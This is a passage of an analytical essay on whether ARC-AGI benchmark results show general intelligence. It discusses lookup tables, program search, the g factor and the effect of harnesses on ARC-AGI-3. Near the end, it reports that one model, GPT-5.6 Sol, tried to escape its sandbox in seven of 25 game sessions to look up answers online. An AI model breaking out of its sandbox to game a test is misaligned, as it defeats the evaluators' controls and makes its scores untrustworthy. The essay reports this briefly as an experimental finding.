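Even if Block is right, his example supports only part of the numbered argument. It shows that we can't infer intelligence from good behaviour on a test alone, because the behaviour doesn't settle how the system produced it. It doesn't show that the machine would fail at other tasks of the same kind, since the machine would succeed in every possible hour-long conversation, on any subject, which is a much wider range than any benchmark covers.

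The example does show why the mechanism matters for prediction. After an hour of excellent conversation, anyone who had seen only the replies would expect the next one to be good too, but someone who knew how the machine worked would know that it had run out of stored replies.

### Why a hybrid is not a lookup table

Block considered the objection that his argument would make every machine unintelligent, because people design them all. He replied that if people built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped produce it. His test is whether somebody had already thought of the particular answer. If the machine in his argument makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun and can be credited with its cleverness.

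By this test, Greenblatt's system was not a lookup table. It solved puzzles he had never looked at, so he could not have written the solutions in advance. Memorisation doesn't seem to have helped it much either. No team could write out a table for ARC, because it would need an entry for every possible set of examples, and a single 30-by-30 grid can be coloured in 10^900 ways.

Greenblatt contributed a method for finding answers, which makes his system more like the machine with general methods that Block was willing to call intelligent. How general the method was is debatable. Proposing candidates and testing them is one of the most general ways to solve problems, but the method also used spreadsheet coordinates and lists of changed cells, which are useful only for grids.

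Another of Block's examples allows for such intermediate cases. Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Block says that a performance is misleading as a sign of intelligence *to the degree* that it echoes someone else's intelligence. Greenblatt's system echoed his intelligence to some degree, just as every student who has had a good teacher echoes that teacher's. Premise 4 is therefore true of Jones but only partly true of the hybrid.

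### How far search gets without a language model

If premise 4 is right, a search that a person designs for the format should do well without a language model. Such searches did do well on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that basic brute-force enumeration had been able to reach up to 50% years earlier. The best single entry in the 2020 competition scored only about 20%, so the 50% figure probably combines puzzles that different programs solved.

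This is a problem for Greenblatt's choice between three claims, because if brute force could reach 50%, then reaching 50% doesn't require learning, and one can reasonably give up his first claim. But the brute-force programs and his system reached similar scores in different ways. The programs combined grid operations that people had chosen for ARC, while GPT-4o, which was built for general use, wrote in an ordinary programming language. This difference can't be seen from the scores alone, as Block would have predicted.

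According to Case and Danger, the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed the puzzles that brute force could solve. That makes it more surprising that AlexNot, Case and Danger's program search without a neural network, scored 13.33% on it. AlexNot looks for the program that describes the examples most compactly. It evolves candidate programs, using hand-coded pattern-matchers based on core knowledge to guide what it tries next.

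AlexNot took about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. The top three teams in the 2025 competition scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% on the private puzzles, at about $0.20 per puzzle according to ARC Prize, so AlexNot was more than 5,000 times cheaper. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's score as on par with theirs. The comparison is loose because AlexNot's score is for public puzzles, which its developers could study.

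AlexNot can get through all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the competition's hardware, which left time to run the winning neural system from 2025 as well. Together they scored 31.53%, 7.5 points more than the neural system had scored alone. The difference is only a rough guide to how much AlexNot added, because the two scores are for different sets of hidden puzzles.

These results support premise 4 for a score of 13% on ARC-AGI-2 and perhaps for 50% on ARC-AGI-1, but not for the 91.25% that Faisal reports for the 2026 winner. Someone may yet design a much better search without a neural network, but until then the regularity of the format and the ingenuity of the designers explain only a small part of the best scores. The rest must come from what the neural networks learned in training, which may include a lot of practice on similar puzzles.

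AlexNot also bears on premise 5. Case and Danger built a second version that uses small amounts of noisy data to work out differential equations, which describe how quantities change. It rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business. The approach therefore works for at least one task unrelated to coloured grids. But Case and Danger had to adapt AlexNot to the new task themselves, as premise 5 predicts.

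### The case against o3

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It appeared a month after OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Pfister and Jud, who worked at Lab42, the Swiss institute that had run earlier ARC competitions, distinguish skill from intelligence, as Chollet does. They consider an agent more intelligent if it can achieve more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge.

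Pfister and Jud think that two features of ARC make it much easier than most real problems. One is that the format already sets how the solver should think about the problem. Every puzzle asks for the simplest rule that turns the inputs into the outputs, and a small set of basic operations is enough to build all the rules. In real life, people often have to work out what kind of problem they are facing. Someone planning a long journey has to decide to balance cost against time before comparing routes. ARC leaves out this step, which Pfister and Jud consider the harder part.

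The examples also let a solver test any number of rules before it submits an answer. They call this "massive trialling", and point out that most of life doesn't allow it. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a mistake while driving can cause a serious accident. A robot can practise picking up a cup in a simulation, but only if people already know enough about cups and hands to build one. They conclude that trying out combinations of predefined operations, which is how they think o3 works, can't be a basis for AGI.

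This is a good criticism of ARC but a weaker one of o3. The paper's evidence about how o3 worked was mainly Chollet's description of a search through programs, which he had called speculation. Nobody is known to have given o3 a list of operations. It scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle in the lower-compute run and 87.5% with over a thousand, so the extra samples account for at most 12 points. It may have tried many rules within each long chain of thought, but people also try many rules when they are stuck.

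Some of their other complaints are more convincing. The competition limited how much computation an entry could use on the test, but not how much its developers could use to train it. Some teams in 2024 trained on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles. Participants could also run their programs on the hidden puzzles several hundred times and keep whatever changes raised the score. All this lets a developer fit a system to the format without seeing any of the hidden puzzles.

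To prevent it, Pfister and Jud propose a benchmark with no common format. A system would have to pursue goals in, say, ten simulated worlds that its developers knew nothing about. In one it might control a robot on Mars and have to build housing for astronauts. In another it might have an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and have to produce a particular chemical element. No system would enter the same world twice. Premises 1 and 2 would then be false, and a good score would be much harder to explain away. Pfister and Jud admit that the worlds would still have things in common, since people have to imagine them and computers have to run them.

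### What a verifier is worth

The coffee machine is a problem for any system that relies on generating many candidates. A model that is right one time in 1,000 will almost always succeed if it can make 8,000 attempts and a perfect verifier picks out a correct one, but it will almost always fail if it has to act on its first attempt.

ARC Prize made this point about o1 in 2024, writing that more compute would keep raising accuracy as long as the search had an external verifier that contained the answer. For ARC, the puzzle writers supply most of such a verifier as worked examples.

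A verifier also has to be strict enough for the difficulty of the problem. Suppose that it passes every right program and also a small share of the wrong ones. This table gives the share of passing programs that are right:

| Chance that one program is right | Passes 1 in 100 wrong programs | Passes 1 in 1,000 | Passes 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
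| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

If a problem is ten times as hard for the model, the verifier has to be about ten times as strict to give the same confidence. Generating more programs doesn't help by itself, because right and wrong ones pass in the same proportion as before.

Many real tasks have no verifier this strict, though proof checkers and thorough software tests come close. A doctor can't try 8,000 treatments on a patient to find one that works, and a company that enters a new market may wait years to find out whether it was a mistake. Experts may not agree even afterwards on whether an essay or a legal strategy was any good. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC results of OpenAI's latest model impressive but no proof of AGI. He suspected that the model would do best where answers can be verified and have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

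But people also struggle without a verifier. Nobody drives well the first time, and learners make many mistakes in an empty car park, next to an instructor with a second brake pedal. The fair question is whether machines depend on verifiers much more than people do, which Pfister and Jud's examples don't show.

Pfister and Jud said that simulation works only where people already understand the conditions. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3, where every wrong move counts against the score, provides some evidence that a system can work out the conditions for itself. In a post that Marcus quotes, ARC Prize says that Astra kept compact notes on the state of a game and on what each control did, and calls this the most precise symbolic model of a new environment it had seen. But a game has fixed rules and losing harms nobody, so playing one is still quite different from driving a car.

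### Borrowed methods and self-made ones

People also depend on tools and methods that others have taught them. Greenblatt told one critic that nobody talks about human organisations or education the way critics talked about his system. In reply to another, he parodied a sceptic who says that humans didn't send anyone to the moon, because it was really humans plus culture plus organisations plus science. The second critic replied that some philosophers do think of cognition as spread across people and their tools.

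The comparison shows that outside help doesn't rule out intelligence, but it doesn't justify inferring generality from a test score. We are cautious about that inference with people too. If a student has memorised a procedure for one type of exam question, a good teacher changes the question before deciding that the student understands. Employers do expect mathematics graduates to cope with unfamiliar problems, but only because of long experience with how such graduates turn out. Nobody has comparable experience with hybrids, and each new one may work differently from the last.

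Premise 2, that a person must design the search, is much more vulnerable, because language models now do some of this design themselves. Frieder's agents, for example, write and test their own programs. If a system can study an unfamiliar format and devise a suitable search, it has the general ability that premise 4 attributes to the designer. Premise 5 then fails too, because no person has to start again for the next format. Frieder's system does not yet do this. A person designed both of its procedures, one for the static puzzles and one for the games.

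A system that designs its own search still needs a verifier, and if it writes the verifier itself, the verifier may reflect the system's misunderstandings. Suppose a company asks an agent for a payroll program, and the agent assumes that overtime starts after 40 hours a week when the contract says 38. The agent bases both the program and its tests on that assumption, so the program passes. More attempts won't reveal the mistake. Finding it requires rereading the contract, which the agent may or may not think to do.

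## The view that AGI is not one property that a test could detect

Some psychologists and philosophers think no test could detect general intelligence because it doesn't exist. This goes further than doubting that a high ARC-AGI score shows general intelligence, since someone with that doubt may still think a better test could detect it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." If she is right, we could know everything about a hybrid system and still be unable to say whether it was AGI.

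### Abilities that conflict

Gopnik argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, but this also makes them poor at long-term planning. *Transmission versus truth*, the Santa Fe Institute's summary of her talk, matches three such abilities to stages of life: exploring in childhood, gathering resources in adulthood, and caring for others and passing on culture in old age. A mind that is very good at one of these will be worse at the others, so it makes little sense to ask which stage is the most intelligent.

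Gopnik, in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, describes childhood as a "high-temperature search" through possible solutions. In a language model, temperature controls how randomly the next token is picked. A higher temperature produces more varied programs, but also more bad ones. A hybrid can partly avoid this trade-off, because the model can generate unusual programs and the verifier can reject the ones that fail. So a trade-off within one mind need not limit a system made of several parts, at least where a verifier exists.

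Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objects to the tests. He points out that schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but this doesn't mean they are more intelligent than their ancestors, who put their effort into growing food. In *There is no such thing as culture-free intelligence* (2022), he argues that psychologists often treat measures such as memory and vocabulary as natural kinds (categories that exist whether or not anyone draws them) when they are products of a culture. A list of tests for AGI would have the same problem.

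A third group objects to the word "general". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, say that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that we feel general only because we can't see our blind spots. They question whether even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess, since an ordinary computer program plays much better.

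Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the paper's four authors, has made a similar argument in public. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis thinks the brain is general because it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have.

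That is true, but "general" rarely means "universal". A general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease. The paper proposes replacing AGI with the concept of a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they can't. This definition keeps Chollet's emphasis on learning, but someone still has to decide which tasks are important.

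### The g factor

The best evidence against Gopnik's view is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and suggested that a single general ability, which he called *g*, was responsible. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two scores rise together perfectly.

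One way to measure *g* is to find the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*:

| Correlation between tests | Share with 4 tests | Share with 10 tests |
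|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 48% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% |

Four completely unrelated tests still give a share of 25%, so a percentage means little without the number of tests.

A large first component doesn't show that the scores have a single cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares a set of thermometers with an economic index. Thermometers agree because something real, the temperature, affects all their readings. An economic index also summarises many numbers, but it doesn't cause any company to succeed.

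They describe two ways in which *g* could be more like the index. In one, any two tests happen to use some of the same mental processes. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes and each test uses a random half of them. Two tests then share about 25 of their 50 processes, so their scores correlate at about 0.5, much as human scores do. With ten tests, the first component accounts for about 55% of the variation, but usually no process is common to all ten.

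In the other explanation, abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to reason, and reasoning helps the child learn more words. Van der Maas and colleagues show that a simple model of this kind gives exactly the same correlations as a model with one underlying cause, so we can't tell from the correlations which is right. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) favours the shared-process explanation, and notes that researchers have searched for over a century without finding a psychological basis for *g*.

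### From people to machines

*g* is a pattern in how people differ from one another, whatever explains it. People have similar brains and learn many of the same things, whereas an engineer can build a machine with one ability and leave out the rest, as with AlphaGo. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that IQ tests at best indicate a wider set of abilities in humans, so a machine's high IQ score doesn't show that it has those abilities.

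Language models show a similar pattern. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. That review also describes an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but presents this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

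Age can also make two measures correlate. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Similarly, a 2019 language model is worse than a 2025 one at nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a typical correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and notes that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of model release dates.

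Even among models released together, benchmark scores might be correlated without one underlying ability causing it. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much smaller component of the scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored high. These models were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matched what Anthropic was thought to be working on.

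In the deep world, a better score on one task is evidence that the system will also do better on tasks nobody has tried, whereas in the contingent world it reflects what the developer has been working on.

### The rise and fall of G

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked how the general factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Most models had no score on many of the benchmarks, so his main results use only four or five benchmarks and at most 22 models. The first four benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, and the fifth covers advanced science.

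On the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation across all models, or 77% after he removed the general improvement over time. He also analysed each period separately, here with the four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
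| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that all the companies first used the same method, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise in areas such as long reasoning and tool use.

The last row provides almost no evidence. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models to remove any real relationship, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. He also says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

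The earlier fall is better supported. Across five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the share dropped from 92% to 77%. But the average score also rose, from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance errors matter more, which would lower the correlations even without specialisation.

When Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, which he reads as a sign that models improve in one area at the expense of another. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the component. Because the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, removing it is much like subtracting a model's average score from each of its scores, and they can't all be above average. The remaining correlations therefore have to average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The positive correlations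 that remained between competition mathematics and advanced science, and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

The study gives good evidence of a strong general factor in language models up to 2024 and weaker evidence that the factor declined. Neither result measures how close any model was to AGI, because a general factor describes how models differ, not how good they are. It also can't reveal a weakness that every model shares, because a test on which every model scores zero, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did for memory storage, doesn't correlate with anything.

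### A profile instead of a verdict

Krakauer thinks a general factor stops being well defined once models use tools, because a model with a code interpreter is a different system from the same model without one.

Hybrids make this problem worse, because adding a program search to a model can improve one score without changing the others. Suppose four language models score 10, 20, 30 and 40 on a puzzle test, and the same on a law exam. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Someone then gives the two weakest models a program search that adds 40 points on the puzzles and does nothing for law. The puzzle scores are now 50, 60, 30 and 40, and the correlation is −0.6. Anyone who used the puzzle scores to guess which model knew the most law would pick the second model, which scored only 20 on the law exam.

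A search that helped with many kinds of tasks would weaken the correlation less. But the general factor would still depend on which combinations of models and tools people had chosen to build, so we could infer little from it about the next combination.

Sceptics would instead list what a system can do. For Greenblatt's 2024 system, the list would include its score on grid puzzles, its need for a verifier and thousands of attempts, and its lack of memory between puzzles. On this view, once the list is complete, there is no further fact about whether the system is AGI.

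*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a more systematic profile. It rates each task by how much of each general ability the task demands, then rates AI systems on the same scales. Unlike a position on a general factor, a system's ratings don't depend on which other systems are in the sample. The paper also uses the demand ratings to predict performance on new tasks.

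Some objections to a single score also apply to a profile. Someone still has to choose the abilities, so Lupyan's complaint about culture still applies. Each entry also generalises. Anyone who writes "Reasoning: high" assumes that skills in reasoning about grids, contracts and engines go together, which is a smaller version of the assumption behind *g*. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) makes a related point about law. The same test results can support the description "general legal reasoning" or the narrower "answering supplied-text legal questions", and the two differ only in what they imply about work that the test didn't include.

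### Clear cases, useful averages and legal thresholds

A vague concept can still have clear cases. Nobody knows exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are obviously bald. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so for any formula that measures general intelligence, another equally plausible one gives a very different answer. But they accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

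Weights matter only when each of two systems is better than the other at something. A system that matched skilled people at every task would be AGI under any weighting. AlexNot, a program search for grid puzzles by Case and Danger, wouldn't be AGI under any sensible weighting. So the sceptics are wrong if they mean that the question never has an answer. Their argument is much stronger for systems such as Frieder's coding agents, which are better than most people at some things and worse at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay uneven like this because it works so differently from a brain. They conclude that one bizarre failure doesn't disprove general intelligence.

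According to Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues reply that no single test is decisive for people either, but that evidence accumulates. With more evidence we can describe a system's abilities more fully, but that doesn't settle how much a lack of memory should count against a gold medal in mathematics.

An average can be useful even if it doesn't measure anything that exists in its own right. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that *g* predicts school results, job performance, income and health, which is useful whether *g* is a cause or a summary. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index is a reasonable way to rank broadly similar language models, but differences between scores are harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*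 compares it to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low even if it is very capable in its own field, so the index could badly underrate a hybrid built for one kind of work.

The most practical reply is that laws, contracts and forecasts need a threshold. A regulator has to know which systems a rule covers, and a judge needs more than a profile of a system's abilities to enforce a clause about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this point about legal triggers and contractual rights, which nobody can apply until the term is defined.

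But a threshold can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to a natural boundary. A country can set its voting age at 18 without believing that people's judgement suddenly improves at that age. The threshold also doesn't have to use the word "AGI". Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". A law could instead cover any system that can break into a computer network without human help, and a contract could list the jobs a system must do and its maximum error rate. Forecasters could predict each of these abilities separately, so that two people who expected the same developments wouldn't seem to disagree just because one of them called the result AGI. People would still argue over what to list, but they could do so before the system was built.

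## Whether the ability comes from the model, the search or the designer

People who discount a score achieved through search often do so because they think the designer's intelligence explains it. This can be partly tested. If the designer's work explains the score, changing the harness should affect it a lot, and changing the model should affect it less. Results on ARC-AGI-3, the version of the benchmark made up of small games with unstated rules, allow both comparisons.

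A harness may contain a person's ideas about how to play the games, or it may only give the model a memory. A large difference in performance between two harnesses therefore doesn't show by itself that the ability came from a designer.

The scores depend on how many levels a system completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. Official scores come from 55 semi-private games, while most independent results come from 25 public games, which are easier by design.

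### The same model with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC Prize tested several models on the semi-private games with two harnesses. Its standard harness keeps only a model's own notes from one move to the next, while its provider adapter also keeps the hidden reasoning. The adapter also uses compaction, summarising a conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize published the scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Faisal reports the other models' scores from ARC Prize's December results.

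| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are not quite like for like, because it scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% two settings lower. The scores at each setting show the effect of the harness more clearly:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
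|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

With the adapter, Astra performed almost equally well at every level of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, its performance depended heavily on effort, although low effort was unexpectedly worse than none. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every setting. At high effort, the run cost $18,817, compared with $40,705 in the standard harness.

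OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) offers an explanation based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its own products.

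OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the fall in output supports its account, since a model that doesn't have to rediscover the rules should think less per move. The scores at zero effort fit that account less well, because the adapter still raised Astra's score by more than 60 points when Astra presumably had little or no hidden reasoning to lose. Compaction may explain this, or Astra may keep some useful hidden state even at zero effort. ARC Prize switched on both features together, so its scores don't separate their effects.

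The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* states its conclusion in its title, but it also points out that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and these features preserve the model's own work. A chess player who forgot her plans after every move and could keep only a few scribbled notes would play much worse, but if she recovered her memory, nobody would credit her next win to the memory instead of to her. The adapter scores are therefore good evidence that memory matters, but hardly any evidence that a designer supplied the ability.

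ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard harness. The harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the scores comparable, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A model that is bad at deciding what to write down also has a real weakness. But a low score in this harness doesn't show that a model can't learn the rules of a game.

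Even a minimal harness involves choices. ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry context forward, at about the time of the test announced in its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every user of a company's service can turn on. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could tolerate this if everyone clearly reported the settings and the cost.

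Parity matters because the harness can change which model comes first. In the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's results table, Fable 5.2 has 97.72% and GPT-6.2 has 100%, presumably because the table lists each model's best score in any permitted harness.

### Different models in the same harness

In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, a gain of 55 points. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the improvement in the model with the change of harness. OpenAI's training must account for most of the 55-point gain, but we can't tell from the scores whether it made Astra better at learning in general or gave it a lot of practice at games.

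Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, varied the model and the harness in the same experiment. Every agent ran in OpenAI's Codex and could write files and run Python. The four harnesses added progressively more requirements:

- The textual harness asked the agent to keep a written description of the game's rules.
- The executable harness also required a program that simulated the game and another that planned moves.
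- The simplification harness added repeated prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification harness added fixed templates and ready-made checking programs. These replayed the agent's past moves in its simulation and compared every cell with what had actually happened.

Rodionov ran each harness with two models at two levels of effort, once on each of the 25 public games. The agents had no general internet access, and their files and prompts did not mention ARC.

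| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| Average | 51.5 | 49.8 | 53.8 | 58.3 | |

The choice of model mattered most: replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 raised the average score by about 24 points, while more reasoning effort raised it by about 14. The designer's extra requirements mattered least, and the best harness beat the worst by less than 9 points. Requiring a simulation lowered GPT-5.5's score at both levels of effort. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the program took effort away from playing the game.

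All four harnesses gave the agent a computer and an uninterrupted conversation, so the study measures the value of extra instructions and tools, not of a computer or a memory. Luck also had a visible effect, since each agent played each game only once. On one game, the verification harness scored 4.8 with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, but between 48 and 100 in the other three settings. A 95-point swing on one game moves a 25-game average by nearly 4 points, more than the verification harness's 1.7-point lead with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort.

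The verification harness came first in every row. If the four harnesses were equally good, a particular one would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, so the advantage is probably real. It was also more expensive, using 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual harness, weighted by price.

### Telling a model to write programs, or leaving it to decide

A system may use program synthesis because its designer required it or because the model turned to it without being told to. Schema, a harness released in July 2026, requires it. The model must turn each game's grid into objects, write the effect of each action as a program, test that program against the moves it has recorded, and then use it to plan. The announcement, which the Hacker News commenter westurner quotes, reports that Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

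Both figures slightly overstate Schema's performance. Its developers first ran every game with Opus 4.8, or with Sol at extra high effort. They then reran any game that scored below 80, using Fable 5 or Sol at maximum effort, and kept the higher score. The 99% therefore combines scores from more than one model.

Jeremy Berman, whose ARC systems had first evolved programs and later evolved written instructions, took the opposite approach in August. According to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), he gave Claude Opus 5 an offline computer running Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a command for making moves, and a log of everything that had happened so far. His prompt didn't ask for any particular tool, such as a simulator or a search program.

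Opus 5 completed 24 of the 25 public games in a single pass and scored 96.2%, or 99.3% with two attempts per game. It wrote 269 programs totaling nearly 12,700 lines, including code to interpret the grid for every game, search functions for 23 games and working simulators for nine. The whole run cost $540, less than reasoning through every move would have cost, because the model could reuse a function thousands of times.

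This is strong evidence against the claim that a person has to design the search, since Berman planned the search himself in 2024 but let the model plan it in 2026. Schema also seems to require more than a strong model needs, because Opus 5 did nearly as well while writing a simulator for fewer than half of the games.

However, a model can be taught to do something unprompted. Anthropic trains its models to work as coding agents, and people also designed Claude Code's instructions and tools. Some of what Berman used to put into his harness may now be part of the model's training.

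When Berman used Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set-up, the score was 73.7%, and Sol took about three times as many actions as Opus 5. In seven of the 25 sessions, Sol tried to escape the sandbox and look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did. Berman changed the coding agent as well as the model, so the 22.5-point difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

### One model in six harnesses

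Several groups have tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games, so its scores give a rough idea of what each kind of help is worth:

| Harness | What it gave Sol | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | Past moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's | Its earlier reasoning, with compaction | 38.3% |
| Berman's | A computer and a log | 73.7% |
| Rodionov's textual harness | A computer, and instructions to describe the rules in writing | 92.3% |
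| Schema | Instructions to write each game as a program, with reruns | 95.4% |
| Rodionov's verification harness | Instructions to write and simplify a program, with tools for checking it | 99.0% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the effort settings vary and the harnesses differ in many other ways, but the large ones are informative. Memory added 25 points to Sol's score but left it below the average for human testers, which OpenAI puts at 48%. With a computer, Sol scored far above that average in every harness.

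Instructions also seem to have helped. Berman's harness and Rodionov's textual harness both gave Sol a computer at the same effort setting, and neither required a simulation, yet their scores differ by almost 19 points. Rodionov instructed the agent to describe the rules, explain each failure before trying again, and look for missed evidence when stuck. The designer contributed these instructions, but they are more like a teacher's advice than a script because they would apply to almost any unfamiliar game.

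A stronger model may need less of this advice. Berman concluded that the stronger the model, the simpler the harness should be. Rodionov found that at maximum effort, Sol completed all 183 public levels even with the textual harness, using 41% fewer actions in total than the human baseline. The verification harness scored 2.8 points higher than the textual harness at maximum effort, compared with 6.6 points higher at extra high effort.

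Smaller models can also do better with fewer prescribed tools. Tufa Labs won an early ARC-AGI-3 prize with an agent that wrote code using Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run locally. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools hurt the model and that it did better when it improvised. General advice and special tools may therefore have quite different effects, though both are called a "harness".

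### Claude Opus 5's jump from 30% to 100%

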